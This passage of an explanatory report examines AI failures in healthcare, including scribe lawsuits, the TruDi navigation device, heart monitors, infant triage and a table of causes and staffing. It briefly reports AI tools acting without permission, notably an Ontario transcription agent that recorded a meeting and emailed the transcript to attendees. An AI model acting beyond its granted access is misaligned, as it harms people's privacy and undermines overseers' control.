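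The lawsuit is a proposed class action, and its claims are allegations. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports a similar federal case from April 2026 about the same scribe. The second case doesn't confirm the claims in the first, but together they suggest that hospitals should be able to prove they asked patients for consent.

### Surgical navigation and two strokes

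The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in October 2021 that it had added AI to the system, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of AI failures. Reuters reports that the software uses machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points.

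In the roughly three years the device was on the market before the change, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In about four years afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons incorrect information about the position of their instruments.

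Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that AI made the device more dangerous. Surgeons may have used it more often after 2021, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The AI's function was to plan a path, but most of the alleged errors concerned the location of instruments, which the system presumably tracked before it had any AI. An investigator would need to establish whether the new software affected the tracking.

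Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph's lawsuit alleges that the TruDi system "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, during sinus surgery in June 2022, and that a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, was injured. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Dean used the same system when he operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Her lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and ignored Dean's warning that it had problems. Reuters could not verify these claims.

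Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury. Both lawsuits were still pending when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. Dean had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent since 2014, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

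During an operation, the surgeon is supposed to notice if the navigation is wrong. Ralph's lawyer has told a judge that the surgeon, Dean, did not realise how close he was to the carotid artery, and cited Dean's records as proof. A court order protects those records, so Reuters could not review them. If the screen did show the wrong position, more time would have helped Dean only if he had another way to check the position.

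The FDA is supposed to catch unsafe devices before they are used in operations, but its reviewers are short of time too. In early 2025, about 15 of the 40 scientists in its main unit for assessing AI devices were laid off or chose to leave. Former employees told Reuters that the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. These staff losses could make future faulty devices harder to catch, but they came too late to explain the two strokes, which happened in 2022 and 2023.

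An investigation can change how many reported failures are attributed to an AI device. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, a fault that needs a different repair from a faulty algorithm. The company has an interest in these conclusions and declined to explain fully what went wrong.

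### Triage without a clinician

In triage, an error can keep a patient from reaching a clinician at all. After the death of Oscar Keenan, a coroner wrote in 2025 that the algorithm for assessing sick newborns and infants seemed inadequate, particularly for serious breathing problems. According to InquestIQ's *Oscar Keenan* (2025), the coroner criticised "total reliance on the algorithm" because the algorithm did not appear to direct early input from clinicians. The coroner, who feared that the problem was widespread, required a response by August 2025.

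The algorithm may have been a fixed list of questions rather than AI, but an AI tool in the same role could fail in the same way. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) describes an NHS chatbot from 2018 that misinterpreted what patients wrote, missed symptoms and sent some people to emergency services unnecessarily. Extra clinicians can't correct a triage decision they never see, but they could help if the tool sent every infant with a breathing problem to a person, regardless of its risk estimate.

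### Causes and staff time

Most of these cases have more than one cause, so they appear more than once in the table.

| Cause | Cases | Would more staff time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | False diabetes diagnosis; English scribe errors; infant triage; surgical navigation (disputed) | It wouldn't have prevented the error, but might have helped staff catch it |
| Output not checked | English scribe errors; the two Oxevision cases | Probably for the scribes; uncertain for Oxevision |
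| Output checked but not corrected | False diabetes diagnosis | Only if it had meant fewer interruptions |
| Action without permission | Ontario; Australian network and California recordings (both alleged) | Very little |
| No owner | Ontario's transcription agent; the alarm that someone reset | Not unless someone had been given the job |

Staff time matters most when a person could have judged an output but nobody checked it. A doctor with another minute per note could have deleted the Prozac entry and probably found the missing "null". In the Oxevision cases, staff needed more time, but they also needed training and managers who noticed false records. If the hospital had only added a nurse, she might have learned from her colleagues to reset alerts.

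Giving clinicians more time does little to fix permissions, because they can't supervise an agent they don't know is in the meeting. In Ontario, controls on the invitation list and the meeting lobby would have worked, and they take less time than the cleanup, in which hospital staff had to contact 65 people about one email.

Giving each alert an owner takes some staff time, but it mainly requires deciding who has the job. An alert could stay open under a named nurse until she records that she has seen the patient. The same rule applies to handoffs between doctors, and it would have made the reset in Harlow much harder to overlook.

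These cases can't show how often each cause occurs. In England, inquests examine deaths like Hart's and Markham's in detail, while a wrong drug name in a letter may never be investigated. Essex also has a public inquiry into its mental health services, so more is known about failures there than in most other places. Known cases also favour errors that somebody could recognise. The London patient was young and healthy, so an invitation to a diabetic screening looked absurd. A 70-year-old with diabetes might have gone to the appointment and never learned about the invented heart disease. In Ontario, the hospital discovered the recording because the agent emailed the transcript to everyone on the list. If the agent had sent it only to its owner, the hospital might still not know about the recording.
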